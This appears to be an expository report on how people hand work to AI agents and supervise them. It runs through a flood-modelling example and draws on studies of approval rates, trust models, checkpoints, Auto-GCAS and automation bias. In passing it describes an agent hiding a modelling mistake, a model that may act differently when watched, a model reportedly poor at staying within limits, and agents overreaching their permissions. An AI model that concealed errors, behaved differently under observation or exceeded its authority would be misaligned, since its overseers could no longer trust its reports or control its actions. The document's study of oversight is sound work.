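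Working this way takes longer, but the planner learns why each activity is there. The hydrologist would likewise learn more by adding the rainfall scenarios one at a time than by approving a finished list of twelve. She would also find it easier to take back the lead later, because she would know what each scenario was for.

However, seeing a plan isn't enough to judge it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use language-model agents for six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. The agents could work well when the plan was good and people were involved where necessary during execution, but people readily trusted plans that were plausible but wrong.

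A flood plan could mislead in the same way. Every step in "Set the buildings, fit the streets, match the marks, run the scenarios, draw the map" belongs there, but none tests the model on anything except the flood it was fitted to. The hydrologist is more likely to notice this if she asks what result at each step would make the agent stop and return to her. At the matching step, only a poor match would do so, which means the agent would continue to the map even if the model matched well for the wrong reasons.

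### What users do while the agent works

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines what happens after people let an agent start. It uses data from whole Claude Code sessions and a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

Anthropic measured the length of Claude's turns, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. After mid-January it fell somewhat, while the number of users was doubling.

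By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

Claude also stopped by itself, asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks grew more complex, its stops increased faster than users' interruptions. A model sorted the reasons for stopping in samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

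| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
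| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users most often stepped in to supply something Claude didn't know, and Claude most often stopped because a choice of approach depended on what the user wanted. Both patterns fit the rule that the better-informed party should lead. Only a small share of Claude's stops were requests for permission. An agent could have every permission it needs and still have to hand back the lead because it lacks information that a decision depends on.

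Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features, such as a mode for agreeing on a plan first, could also affect how often it asks. So the increase in questions with more complex work shows that Claude responds to difficulty, but not that it asks the right questions.

### Why experienced users interrupt more

The company's preferred explanation is that people change how they supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop one halfway. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users let the agent lead much of the execution but can still take over.

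The study mentions two other explanations. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of who is supervising. Also, the product starts with manual approval, so some of the change may come from users finding the setting to turn off file-edit approvals they never wanted, rather than from growing trust in the agent.

The rise along the curve may overstate how much individual users changed. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These people probably differed from the average newcomer from the start, and newcomers who disliked the agent may have left before they became experienced.

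Interruptions per turn also depend on how much happens in a turn. Experienced users interrupted 1.8 times as often per turn as beginners, but if their turns also contained 1.8 times as many actions, both groups interrupted equally often per action. This is plausible, since experts in the company's later study triggered 2.4 times as many actions per message as novices, although expertise in a task is not the same as experience with the product.

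Anthropic's own staff showed the opposite trend. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models and the product were improving during those months, and interventions per session can fall while interventions per turn rise. Still, frequent interruption is not a reliable sign of a skilled supervisor, because a better agent should need less of it.

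The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The data can't show whether they watched those turns and saw nothing wrong or weren't watching. Telling these explanations apart would require following the same users over time on similar tasks and checking whether they interrupted the turns that contained mistakes. On present evidence, many people seem to move from approving to intervening, but it is unknown whether they catch more errors as a result.

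The pattern may also be specific to software. Anthropic notes that people can test and compare code before releasing it, and that the shift may be slower where checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it. The hydrologist can watch the agent refit streets all afternoon without seeing anything that would help her decide when to interrupt. Among the agents that customers had built, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. If involvement also falls as work becomes conceptually harder, people will be stepping back where their judgement is most useful.

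### When the work gets stuck

In *Situational Adaptive Autonomy in Human-AI Cooperation*, Salikutluk, Frodl and colleagues condense the ten levels of automation into four degrees of initiative for a robot that shares a workspace with a person. With no initiative, the robot doesn't mention more urgent work and stops if it meets a problem. With low initiative it lists alternatives, and with moderate initiative it proposes one and waits for approval. With full initiative it acts and then, if the person seems available, asks whether that was all right.

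Salikutluk and colleagues expect teams to benefit from more machine initiative as tasks become more complex. Afroogh and colleagues advised nearly the reverse, with the person taking more of the lead. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because Salikutluk and colleagues leave the goal to the person and don't let the robot debate it. Their planned task is sorting the contents of boxes. Their advice suits an agent whose solver keeps crashing, but not one that is unsure how large a flood to plan for. It is still a proposal, with no results from people.

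*Effects of Proactive Dialogue Strategies on Human-Computer Trust* (Kraus, Wagner and Minker, 2020) compared a talking assistant that waited for requests with others that notified the user, made suggestions or intervened. Users generally trusted the assistant more when it gave notifications or suggestions than when it intervened. For the crashed scenario, this favours proposing the coarser grid over switching to it. But the finding doesn't show that the suggestions are good, and a user can approve a politely proposed grid that is too coarse to show the culvert.

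People also want to change roles themselves, and they don't always do so at the right time. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 club chess players shared each move with an AI partner. One partner named the type of piece and the other picked the move, and the player chose which role to take on every turn. The players changed roles on 405 of 1,167 moves.

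Many players felt that naming the piece gave them more control. They tended to name it themselves when they feared a blunder and to let the AI name it when they had too many options. One player began restricting the AI after an early move lost a knight. Others tested it on turns with an obvious answer, much as the hydrologist tested the agent on roughness values she already knew.

A computer's measure of how critical the position was did not differ between turns when players switched roles and when they kept them. The players' own sense of difficulty seems to have mattered more. Moves after a switch were worse, with an expected loss in the position's value about 29% higher than on other turns. Switching may have caused this, since players had to think about the division of work as well as the game, which one player called "double thinking". But players may also have switched because they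 were already confused, in which case they would have moved badly in either role.

Players' eyes wandered more over the board before they switched roles. The researchers hope that an AI could use such signals to offer a change of roles at a good moment, but their results give little support for relying on eye movements. A program that used all the available information scored 0.56 at predicting switches, compared with 0.39 for random guessing. It scored 0.51 using only the position on the board and 0.42 using only gaze and timing. The agent would do better to ask the hydrologist whether they want to take over the crashed scenario.

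A conversation with a language model is usually kept as one long record. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that ideas abandoned along the way stay in that record and can interfere with later work, even after the user and the AI get unstuck. In the paper's experimental system, the user can switch off individual messages without deleting them. The AI can suggest starting a separate branch or returning to the main line, but nothing changes until the user approves. The hydrologist could use the same arrangement after rejecting the coarser grid. Otherwise the agent might bring the grid back two hours later because the messages discussing it as an option are still in the record.

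### Checking and release

When the agent reports that the streets are finished, it has met an obligation, and by the conventions of dialogue the lead returns to the person who set the task. The hydrologist can easily miss this if the agent announces its next tests in the same message. An agent that fitted the model to the old marks will naturally propose a closer look at those marks, so the hydrologist should take the lead at least long enough to choose the tests, and can then give it back to the agent for the calculations.

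She needs the lead again for the release. In the sample of actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure doesn't measure how much damage one such action could do. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt the work far less than requiring it for every action, and it would still cover the email to the council.

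### Handing the lead back

An agent that returns the lead has to return enough understanding to use it. "The scenario failed. What should I do?" makes the hydrologist responsible for a problem she knows almost nothing about. A better message would be:

> The two-storm scenario has crashed four times, always where the side stream meets the railway. A coarser grid there would probably let it finish, but could hide water passing under the embankment. The survey shows no culvert. Do you know of one? I have stopped this scenario, kept all the results and continued with the other three, which don't depend on your answer. I need your answer by noon tomorrow to finish on time.

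She learns from this what happened, what the agent would do, why it hasn't done it, which fact she might have, and what will happen while she thinks. She can answer without reconstructing four failed runs.

The agent must also judge whether she is ready. Salikutluk and colleagues propose that their robot tell or ask a person something only when it estimates, from its model of her, that she can understand and reply. She may be online but in the middle of the sewer survey, or free to talk but unaware that the agent changed the grid on Tuesday. Someone who knows the project well may need only the question about the culvert, while a colleague covering for her would first need the map and the last few decisions.

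Her reply is better evidence that she is ready than her presence is. "Yes, a brick culvert about a metre wide, just east of the bridge" shows that she has understood the problem. "Okay" doesn't answer the question, so the agent should ask something narrower or wait until she has time.

If the agent can't reach her, its safest course is usually to leave the work in a state that can wait. Salikutluk and colleagues would let the machine take more initiative when the person is unavailable and only immediate action can prevent the whole task from failing. That is reasonable for pausing the runs before they fill the disk, but not for deleting someone else's files to make room, because her absence doesn't expand what the agent is authorised to do. She can make such cases easier by writing down beforehand which emergency actions the agent may take, and limiting them to ones that stop or preserve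 things.

The agent must also hand the lead back while there is still something to decide. Suppose it uses the coarser grid on Tuesday, builds every later result on it, and asks her about the culvert at ten to six on Wednesday. She can still say no, but the agent already made the important choice on Tuesday, and with the council meeting the next day, she would have to choose between a doubtful map and none.

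## How timescale changes what can be handed over

If the agent asks about the culvert on Tuesday morning, the hydrologist has time to ring a colleague, look through old photographs or walk down to the railway. If it asks on Wednesday with ten minutes left, she can only guess, even though she and the agent know just as much about floods as they did on Tuesday.

*Systemic oversimplification limits the potential for human-AI partnership* argues that the division of labour between people and AI depends on how certain the information is, how much time is available and how complex the problem is. Time affects the other two. With a week, the hydrologist can reduce the uncertainty and break a complex problem into parts, but with a minute she has to use what she already knows or a rule somebody worked out earlier. Time also determines how much an agent can do before anyone looks, and how much evidence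 a person can gather about it.

### Seconds: settling trust in advance

Military pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground because they have lost track of which way is up or passed out in a hard turn. Engineers first tried to prevent these crashes with warnings, which rely on the pilot to act even though the pilot in the most danger is the least able to. A military review in 2005–06 found that the rate of such crashes had not changed despite numerous warning systems. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, explain why warnings were not enough. Pilots turned them off because too many were false, an unconscious pilot could not respond, and even an alert one might misread the warning or fly the wrong escape.

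The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, acts without first getting the pilot's approval. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain and checks its projected path against the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

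The difficult design question was when the system should take over. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Previous efforts had used height above the ground to define a nuisance recovery, one that starts too early. These tests used time instead, because a diving aircraft has much less time to pull up than one flying nearly level at the same height. Pilots accepted a recovery if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.

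Those 1.5 seconds also had to allow for all the errors in the terrain map, the sensors and the prediction of the manoeuvre. If those errors had required a two-second margin, the designers would have had to choose between a system that annoyed pilots and one that sometimes pulled up too late.

The designers of Auto-GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, ranked three principles in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. If half the pilots at risk had turned it off, a system that could prevent 98% of crashes would prevent only 49%, so a slightly less capable system that no pilot minded leaving on could save more lives.

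The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability, a manoeuvre that matched their training, and two arrows on the display that move together as a takeover approaches. When researchers asked test pilots for the highest level of automation they would accept here, 65% chose level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts and then always informs the person. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers, and 80% of them chose the same level.

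Test pilots see far more of a new system than other pilots do. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, followed operational F-16 pilots through the first year of a field study and found that they generally trusted Auto-GCAS appropriately but kept a "healthy skepticism". Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who worked on the system, told AOPA, a pilots' association, that opinion had completely reversed in its favor within weeks of its introduction in 2014. He had an interest in its success, but the field study is consistent with his account.

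Few of these pilots could have learned to trust Auto-GCAS from their own emergencies, because only about 12% of the 142 operational pilots in one survey had experienced an activation. The rest had to rely on training, other people's stories and the system's record, which was unusually good. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. If these count as independent trials, the calculation used for the hydrologist's overnight tests puts the failure rate in similar conditions below about 0.2%. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots. According to Popular Science, two pilots it saved had passed out over Nevada, about six months apart.

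Even well-founded trust can change the conditions that justified it. The system is designed for pilots who fly as they did before, but the arrows also show them how much closer to the ground they can go. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively, and Ho and colleagues found that the arrows could change how pilots fly on operations.

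Auto-GCAS makes its decision in an instant, but people spent three decades preparing for it. They fixed the trigger, the action and the return of control beforehand, and everyone already agreed that the aircraft should not hit the ground. The flood project has only a few decisions like that, such as pausing the runs when the disk is nearly full. Choosing which flood the wall must withstand is not one of them, even if the choice is still open on Wednesday night and the hydrologist is in a hurry. Nobody has prepared a sound rule for the agent to apply, and she can still ask the council to wait a week.

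### Minutes to hours: errors between checks

For most of the agent's work, the hydrologist has time to step in if she looks, but mistakes can build up before she does. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that n steps are all right is 0.99ⁿ, or about 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. This compounding is one reason METR's time horizons are so much shorter at high reliability.

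The 37% depends on two assumptions, and neither is very realistic.

Errors often come in clusters. In one job out of five, the aerial photographs might be so poor that each step has a 5% chance of going wrong, while nothing goes wrong in the other four. The average error rate would still be 1% per step, but about 80% of 100-step jobs would be flawless and the bad jobs would average five errors each. The hydrologist would then learn more from checking the photographs before the work starts than from counting the agent's steps.

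One error can also cause others. If the agent misreads the ground survey at step 10, it may adjust every later step to fit the wrong levels. This doesn't change the chance of a flawless job, but it makes a flawed one worse, and perhaps harder to spot because all the parts fit together.

The calculation also assumes that every error stays in the work. An agent that fixed four out of five of its mistakes would leave an error in only 0.2% of steps, and its chance of finishing 100 steps without one would be about 82%, roughly the same as if it fixed none and the job were only 20 steps long. But Kirgis and colleagues found that agents mostly correct the mistakes that give them a signal, so the same agent could be safe for hundreds of steps of file handling but unsafe for twenty steps of preparing buildings.

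### Where to put the checkpoints

A checkpoint is a planned point at which the agent's work must pass a check before anything else builds on it. Checking too often wastes time, and checking too rarely means redoing a lot of work after an error. Suppose a check delays the project by c minutes, redoing a step takes r minutes, and each step has a small chance q of going wrong. If the hydrologist checks every n steps, an error will on average be about halfway back to the last check, so the agent will have to redo about n/2 steps. The delay per step is then roughly:

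c/n + qnr/2

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives:

n = √(2c / qr)

If a check takes 10 minutes, redoing a step takes 5 minutes and each step has a 1% chance of error, n is √(20/0.05), or 20 steps. Over 100 steps, she would lose about 100 minutes, half to checking and half to repairs. She would lose more than three hours on average if she checked only once, at the end, and nearly 17 hours if she checked every step. These figures hold only if her checks find every error and the repairs are sound.

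Because of the square root, if the hydrologist switches to an agent that makes a quarter as many errors, the best interval only doubles, to 40 steps. A better agent should run longer between checks, but people who lengthen the run in proportion to its reliability will check too rarely.

Checking in stages lets fewer errors through only when errors are easier to see early. If the hydrologist catches nine errors in ten whenever she looks, the final model has about a 90% chance of being free of errors whether she checks in five stages or once at the end. In the flood model, errors are often easier to see early, because fitting the streets can hide a mistake in the buildings. Equal spacing is therefore only a starting point. She should move each checkpoint to just before the work that would hide an error, copy it many times or make it impossible to undo.

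| Checkpoint | What the hydrologist checks | Why it can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| After loading the ground survey | A few levels she knows, and the units | Every later step uses the survey |
| After setting the buildings | The large public buildings, on a map | Street roughness can compensate for a mistake |
| After fitting the streets | Values at the edge of their range, and some high-water marks kept out of the fitting | Every scenario will repeat an error |
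| After the first scenario | Where the water goes, and why | The other runs use the same settings |
| Before the map goes out | The map, the failed runs and the unresolved doubts | She can't take back what the council has read |

The gaps between these checkpoints will be uneven. Loading the survey may take five steps and fitting the streets forty, so the formula suggests an extra check somewhere in the forty. A script could do this by testing whether values have drifted towards the edge of their range, without taking up the hydrologist's time. By the same formula, intervals can be shorter when checks take less effort.

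Before she reaches each check, she should decide what she will do if it fails. By the third checkpoint she will have spent a day on the model, and she will be tempted to accept a poor result on the marks she kept back as good enough. A rule written on Monday, such as "if half of these marks are out by more than 20 centimetres, go back to the buildings", makes that harder.

### Days to months: learning to trust

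The hydrologist's trust in the agent will change over longer periods as she works with it. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues studied the start of this process in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021). They had 20 people guide a simulated rescue robot through a disaster site to a victim and back, five times in one session. People could drive the robot with a joypad or mark points on a map for it to drive to by itself.

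Ten participants made all the switches between the two modes themselves (human-initiative control). With the other ten, the robot could switch as well (mixed-initiative control). Its software compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the expected speed from a planner. The researchers had tuned this software on the switches that earlier operators made when progress was poor. In each trial, they hindered the robot with 30 seconds of noise in its laser sensor and, at another moment, the person with 30 seconds of puzzles about rotated shapes.

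After each trial, participants rated statements from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Human-initiative, first trial | Fifth trial | Mixed-initiative, first trial | Fifth trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 4.35 | 4.55 | 4.60 | 4.90 |
| Trust in oneself | 4.15 | 4.70 | 3.75 | 4.50 |
| Shared understanding | 4.25 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.80 |

All three rises were statistically significant in the mixed-initiative group, and none was in the human-initiative group. But the experiment doesn't establish that people come to trust a machine faster when it can take the lead. Trust in the robot rose by 0.3 in one group and 0.2 in the other, with ten people in each, and Chiou and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' average ratings. The ratings also started so near the top of the scale that they had little room to rise.

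The rise in self-trust may matter more, because in Lee and Moray's model reliance depends on how far people's trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in themselves. In the mixed-initiative group that gap shrank from 0.85 to 0.40, because people gained more confidence in themselves than in the robot. So someone can trust a machine more after a week of working with it and still be less inclined to let it lead.

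Participants in the mixed-initiative group who felt that they and the robot understood each other switched modes less often and finished faster. Understanding may have helped them avoid unnecessary switches, or a smooth run may have made them feel understood.

Five trials in one session cover far less time than months of work. Wang (2025) covers a longer period, with over 200 hours of flight-test data from 2021 to 2023 on an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot on board. It found that changes in the underlying factors altered people's trust, their trust thresholds and their behaviour. Someone who starts approving an agent's work automatically, as many experienced Claude Code users do, may therefore have come to trust it more, or to require less trust before relying on it. The flight data come from normal operations, so they provide little evidence about what happens after a serious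 failure.

### Trust as a running count

Yaohui Guo and X. Jessie Yang have proposed a simple model in which trust follows a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing an uncertain probability. The model keeps two running totals. Each success adds a fixed weight to α, each failure adds a fixed weight to β, and the predicted level of trust is:

Trust = α / (α + β)

Failures usually carry more weight because people react to them more strongly. For example, both totals might start at 2, with a weight of 1 for a success and 3 for a failure.

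| What has happened | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Five successes | 7 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Then one failure | 7 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Then ten successes | 17 | 5 | 0.77 |
| Then one more | 18 | 5 | 0.78 |

Five successes built the trust, and it took eleven to rebuild it after a single failure.

With these weights, trust in an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would settle at about 0.75, however long the person worked with it. Reacting strongly to one failure can be reasonable, because it may reveal a weakness that a run of easy successes had hidden. But the rule for acting or asking already accounts for the harm a failure does. People who also give failures extra weight because of that harm count it twice, and they will keep work that the agent should have.

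People's initial trust matters too, and those who manage automation sometimes try to set it. Hussein and colleagues describe an experiment by Clare in which people supervised several unmanned vehicles. A model had predicted that lowering their initial trust would improve results because they would step in more. Instead, it made no overall difference to performance, and the people with lowered trust made more errors, perhaps because stepping in so often overloaded them. Only frequent video-gamers, who had attention to spare, did better. Telling a busy hydrologist to be more suspicious of her agent could also lead to more errors and no overall improvement unless she gets more time to check it.

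The Beta model treats every failure the same, which is its main weakness for work like hers. A misjudged gravel yard and an unauthorised email to the council would lower trust by the same amount, and eleven good maps would make up for either. She needs at least two counts, one for the quality of the agent's work and one for whether it keeps to its limits. A job should be included in the second count only if the agent had a real opportunity to overstep.

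### Winning trust back

After a failure, an agent can apologise, explain or do better next time. All three can affect people's trust, but some give people much more reason to trust the agent again than others.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, used a simulated office evacuation to test apologies and promises from a robot that had made a mistake. These could restore trust when the robot next asked the person to follow it, but not straight after the mistake. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot that repeatedly let down its human co-worker. None fully restored how trustworthy people thought the robot was, and denials were the least effective.

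The evacuation result is slightly alarming because the better-timed apology increased people's trust even though the robot had become no more reliable since its mistake. An agent that apologizes just before it asks for the lead again may also be increasing people's trust without giving them a better reason for it.

An explanation can give people a reason to trust a machine if it is true and they can check it. Ho and colleagues found that F-16 pilots tended to attribute faults in Auto-GCAS to hardware problems, which helped to preserve their trust in the system. That is reasonable when the question is whether the software makes sound decisions, but it is less reassuring to a pilot who is about to pass out, because a failed sensor could be just as deadly as a bad algorithm. If the flood agent attributes an error in its map to a corrupted survey file, the hydrologist can open the file and check.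 She should also ask why the agent didn't detect the corruption, because the next file may be corrupted too.

Changed behavior is the best evidence, but people can be slow to respond to it. Chiou and colleagues cite an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which a robot became less reliable and then recovered. Participants took longer to switch back after the recovery than they had taken to switch away. A small disappointment, however, may need no repair beyond ordinary good performance. In Chiou and colleagues' own experiment, three people in the mixed-initiative group lowered their ratings in the fourth trial, perhaps after a few unlucky interactions, but the group's average reached its highest level in the fifth.

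The hydrologist can shorten the wait by testing for the fault directly. In the overnight tests, the agent smoothed the streets to hide a mistake in the buildings. Eleven successful maps would not show whether it had stopped, because there might have been no mistake to hide. She could put new mistakes into copies of the model, in different places than before, and see whether the agent warns her. Three or four warnings would be better grounds for letting it fit the streets again than months of work without problems, though they would not justify handing over anything else.

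### Restoring access, and changing versions

Organisations face the same decision on a larger scale. In July 2026, OpenAI described withdrawing one of its models, built to work on a task for long periods, from internal use. It later let staff use the model again, with monitoring.

Withdrawal stops further harm while people work out the cause. It can then be reasonable to use the model again under monitoring, even before trust has fully recovered. Monitoring makes somebody more likely to notice if the model misbehaves, though it doesn't make the model more likely to behave well. The monitored period also provides the evidence needed to decide whether to widen access.

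That evidence is limited because the monitoring itself may explain the model's good record. Someone may have stopped its mistakes early, or the model may act differently when it detects that it is being watched. If OpenAI or the hydrologist later wanted to relax the monitoring, doing so for a few low-risk tasks and keeping a full record for later inspection would be safer than removing it everywhere after a month without problems. The restored permissions should also be narrower than the original ones wherever the failure showed that the model did not need the broader access.

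A harder problem arises when developers replace the model that earned the trust, which they do every few months, often keeping a similar name and the same window on the screen. If the hydrologist's trust followed the Beta model above, 100 successes would have raised it to 0.98. Now suppose an update makes the agent wrong half the time. Her trust would take 24 jobs, 12 of them failures, to fall to 0.75. The long record of successes would keep her trust stable, so she would be slow to notice that the record described a different system.

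She could keep only a tenth of the old record when the version changes. Her trust would start at 0.86, and one success and one failure would bring it down to 0.72. A tenth is an arbitrary choice, and one fraction is unlikely to suit everything she trusts the agent to do.

Auto-GCAS offers a better way to separate the knowledge that carries over to a new aircraft from the knowledge that doesn't. Niedober and colleagues explain that the 1.5-second rule applies to all aircraft because it describes what pilots accept. The escape manoeuvre depends on aerodynamics, so engineers have to model it again for each type of aircraft. When the technology moved to the F-35 in 2019, engineers could reuse what they knew about pilots, but not what they knew about the F-16's turning performance.

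In the flood project, the hydrologist's tests, checkpoints and written limits are like the 1.5-second rule. They describe her needs and the town's, so a new version can start with all of them in place. She can retest its skill at fitting streets overnight with the same script, using fresh values in case its training included the old ones. If it passes, it can take over the paved streets the next morning, since it would be wasteful to spend a year establishing what 60 tests can show.

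She has less reason to carry over her trust in the old version's restraint, since a new version can be more capable but worse at staying within limits, as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly was. Restraint also takes longer to test. She should not give the new version an email account until she has seen it stop at a few limits it had reason to cross, even if the old version had an account for a year and never misused it.

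The model version can also change without her knowing. If the developer updates the model on Tuesday night, half of the streets may come from one version and half from another. She can ask for a fixed version for the length of the project, or have the agent's software record the version with every run. If she can do neither, she can repeat five of the overnight tests each morning and compare the answers with the previous day's before letting the agent continue.

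## How supervision fails after the handover

Suppose the map reaches the council on time and the hydrologist uses the same agent for six more towns. She had good grounds for the first handover, because she had tested the agent, written down its limits and chosen her checkpoints. By the sixth town, all of that is still in the project file, but she hasn't fitted a street herself for a year and she answers most of the agent's requests within a second or two. If the agent got worse now, she would be slower to notice and less able to take over.

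### Fading attention and skill

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this decline among people who ran automated factories and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can, which usually leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both jobs.

Experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A common remedy was to make operators log the readings. But people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as the hydrologist can press "approve" without reading the request.

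Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long spell of only watching, the expert may perform like the beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. An operator usually takes over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running. The hydrologist would take back the streets in the seventh town only if the agent had failed on them, so her first fitting job in a year would be unusually hard.

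Bainbridge also worried that the plants of her day relied on skills that operators had learned before automation. A junior hydrologist who has only ever seen an agent fit the streets would have no such skills.

Automation can also hide a failure by compensating for it. When an engine on a China Airlines flight lost power, the autopilot lowered the left wing to compensate, and the crew did not notice the problem. Once they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived. The flood agent similarly smoothed the streets to make up for a mistake in the buildings.

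Bainbridge's most pessimistic point is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, even an alert operator cannot tell which of its decisions to accept. She called judging them "an impossible task". That seems right for a controller whose decisions come too fast for anyone to follow. It is less convincing for work with an easy independent check, since someone can confirm a water balance without being good at hydraulics. Street values are somewhere in between, and they become harder to judge as the hydrologist forgets what a plausible one looks like. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review published three decades later, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

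### Complacency and automation bias

In this literature, complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it seems reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other information, even when that information is correct. This bias leads to two kinds of error. If the agent doesn't mention a culvert and the hydrologist assumes there isn't one, she makes an error of omission. If its map shows deep water where photographs of the flood show dry ground, and she believes the map, she makes an error of commission.

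In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and traced both complacency and automation bias to attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. This is nearly always the case with an agent, because people hand work over largely to get on with something else. Experts and beginners both show these tendencies, and training does not easily remove either one.

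People may not know that they are prone to this. In a simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, pilots received a false automated alert telling them to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

Checking rarely can be reasonable, however. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, since even someone who checks as often as the machine's reliability justifies will miss some failures. After a year of good maps, the hydrologist should check less often than she did in the first week. She has become complacent if she checks less often than the risk of error justifies, or if she still opens the map at every checkpoint but no longer compares it with anything.

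### What an approval shows

This decline is easier to study in people who supervise agents, because their approvals are recorded. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approved 97% of the prompts that asked permission for a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

The 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If only one in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Checking whether people are reviewing the prompts requires knowing which ones they should have refused.

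Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands. In auto mode, a language model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

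| | Automated check stopped it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while the automated check stopped 89.0%. The testers would also have added little as a second check. They stopped six of the 116 commands that got past the automated check, or about 5%, so using both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%. The table fills in some of Anthropic's counts by subtraction.

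Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue doesn't explain the whole failure, because testers missed roughly five in six dangerous commands even early on. If people who approve quickly see more prompts, they would also make up more of the later results, which may explain some of the drop.

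The 13.6% may not hold for everyone who supervises an agent. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about, and they may have assumed that nothing in it was dangerous. They also had no project of their own, so they lacked knowledge that a developer might have, such as that a folder about to be deleted holds the only copy of last month's work. But knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful than usual, so the net effect of the setting is unclear.

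Human review worked much better in another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). People who approved actions one at a time allowed 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the task (40.3%). Each participant faced seven such actions, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary prompts. People may be better at catching problems they meet more often. That probably explains part of the difference, but the tasks also differed.

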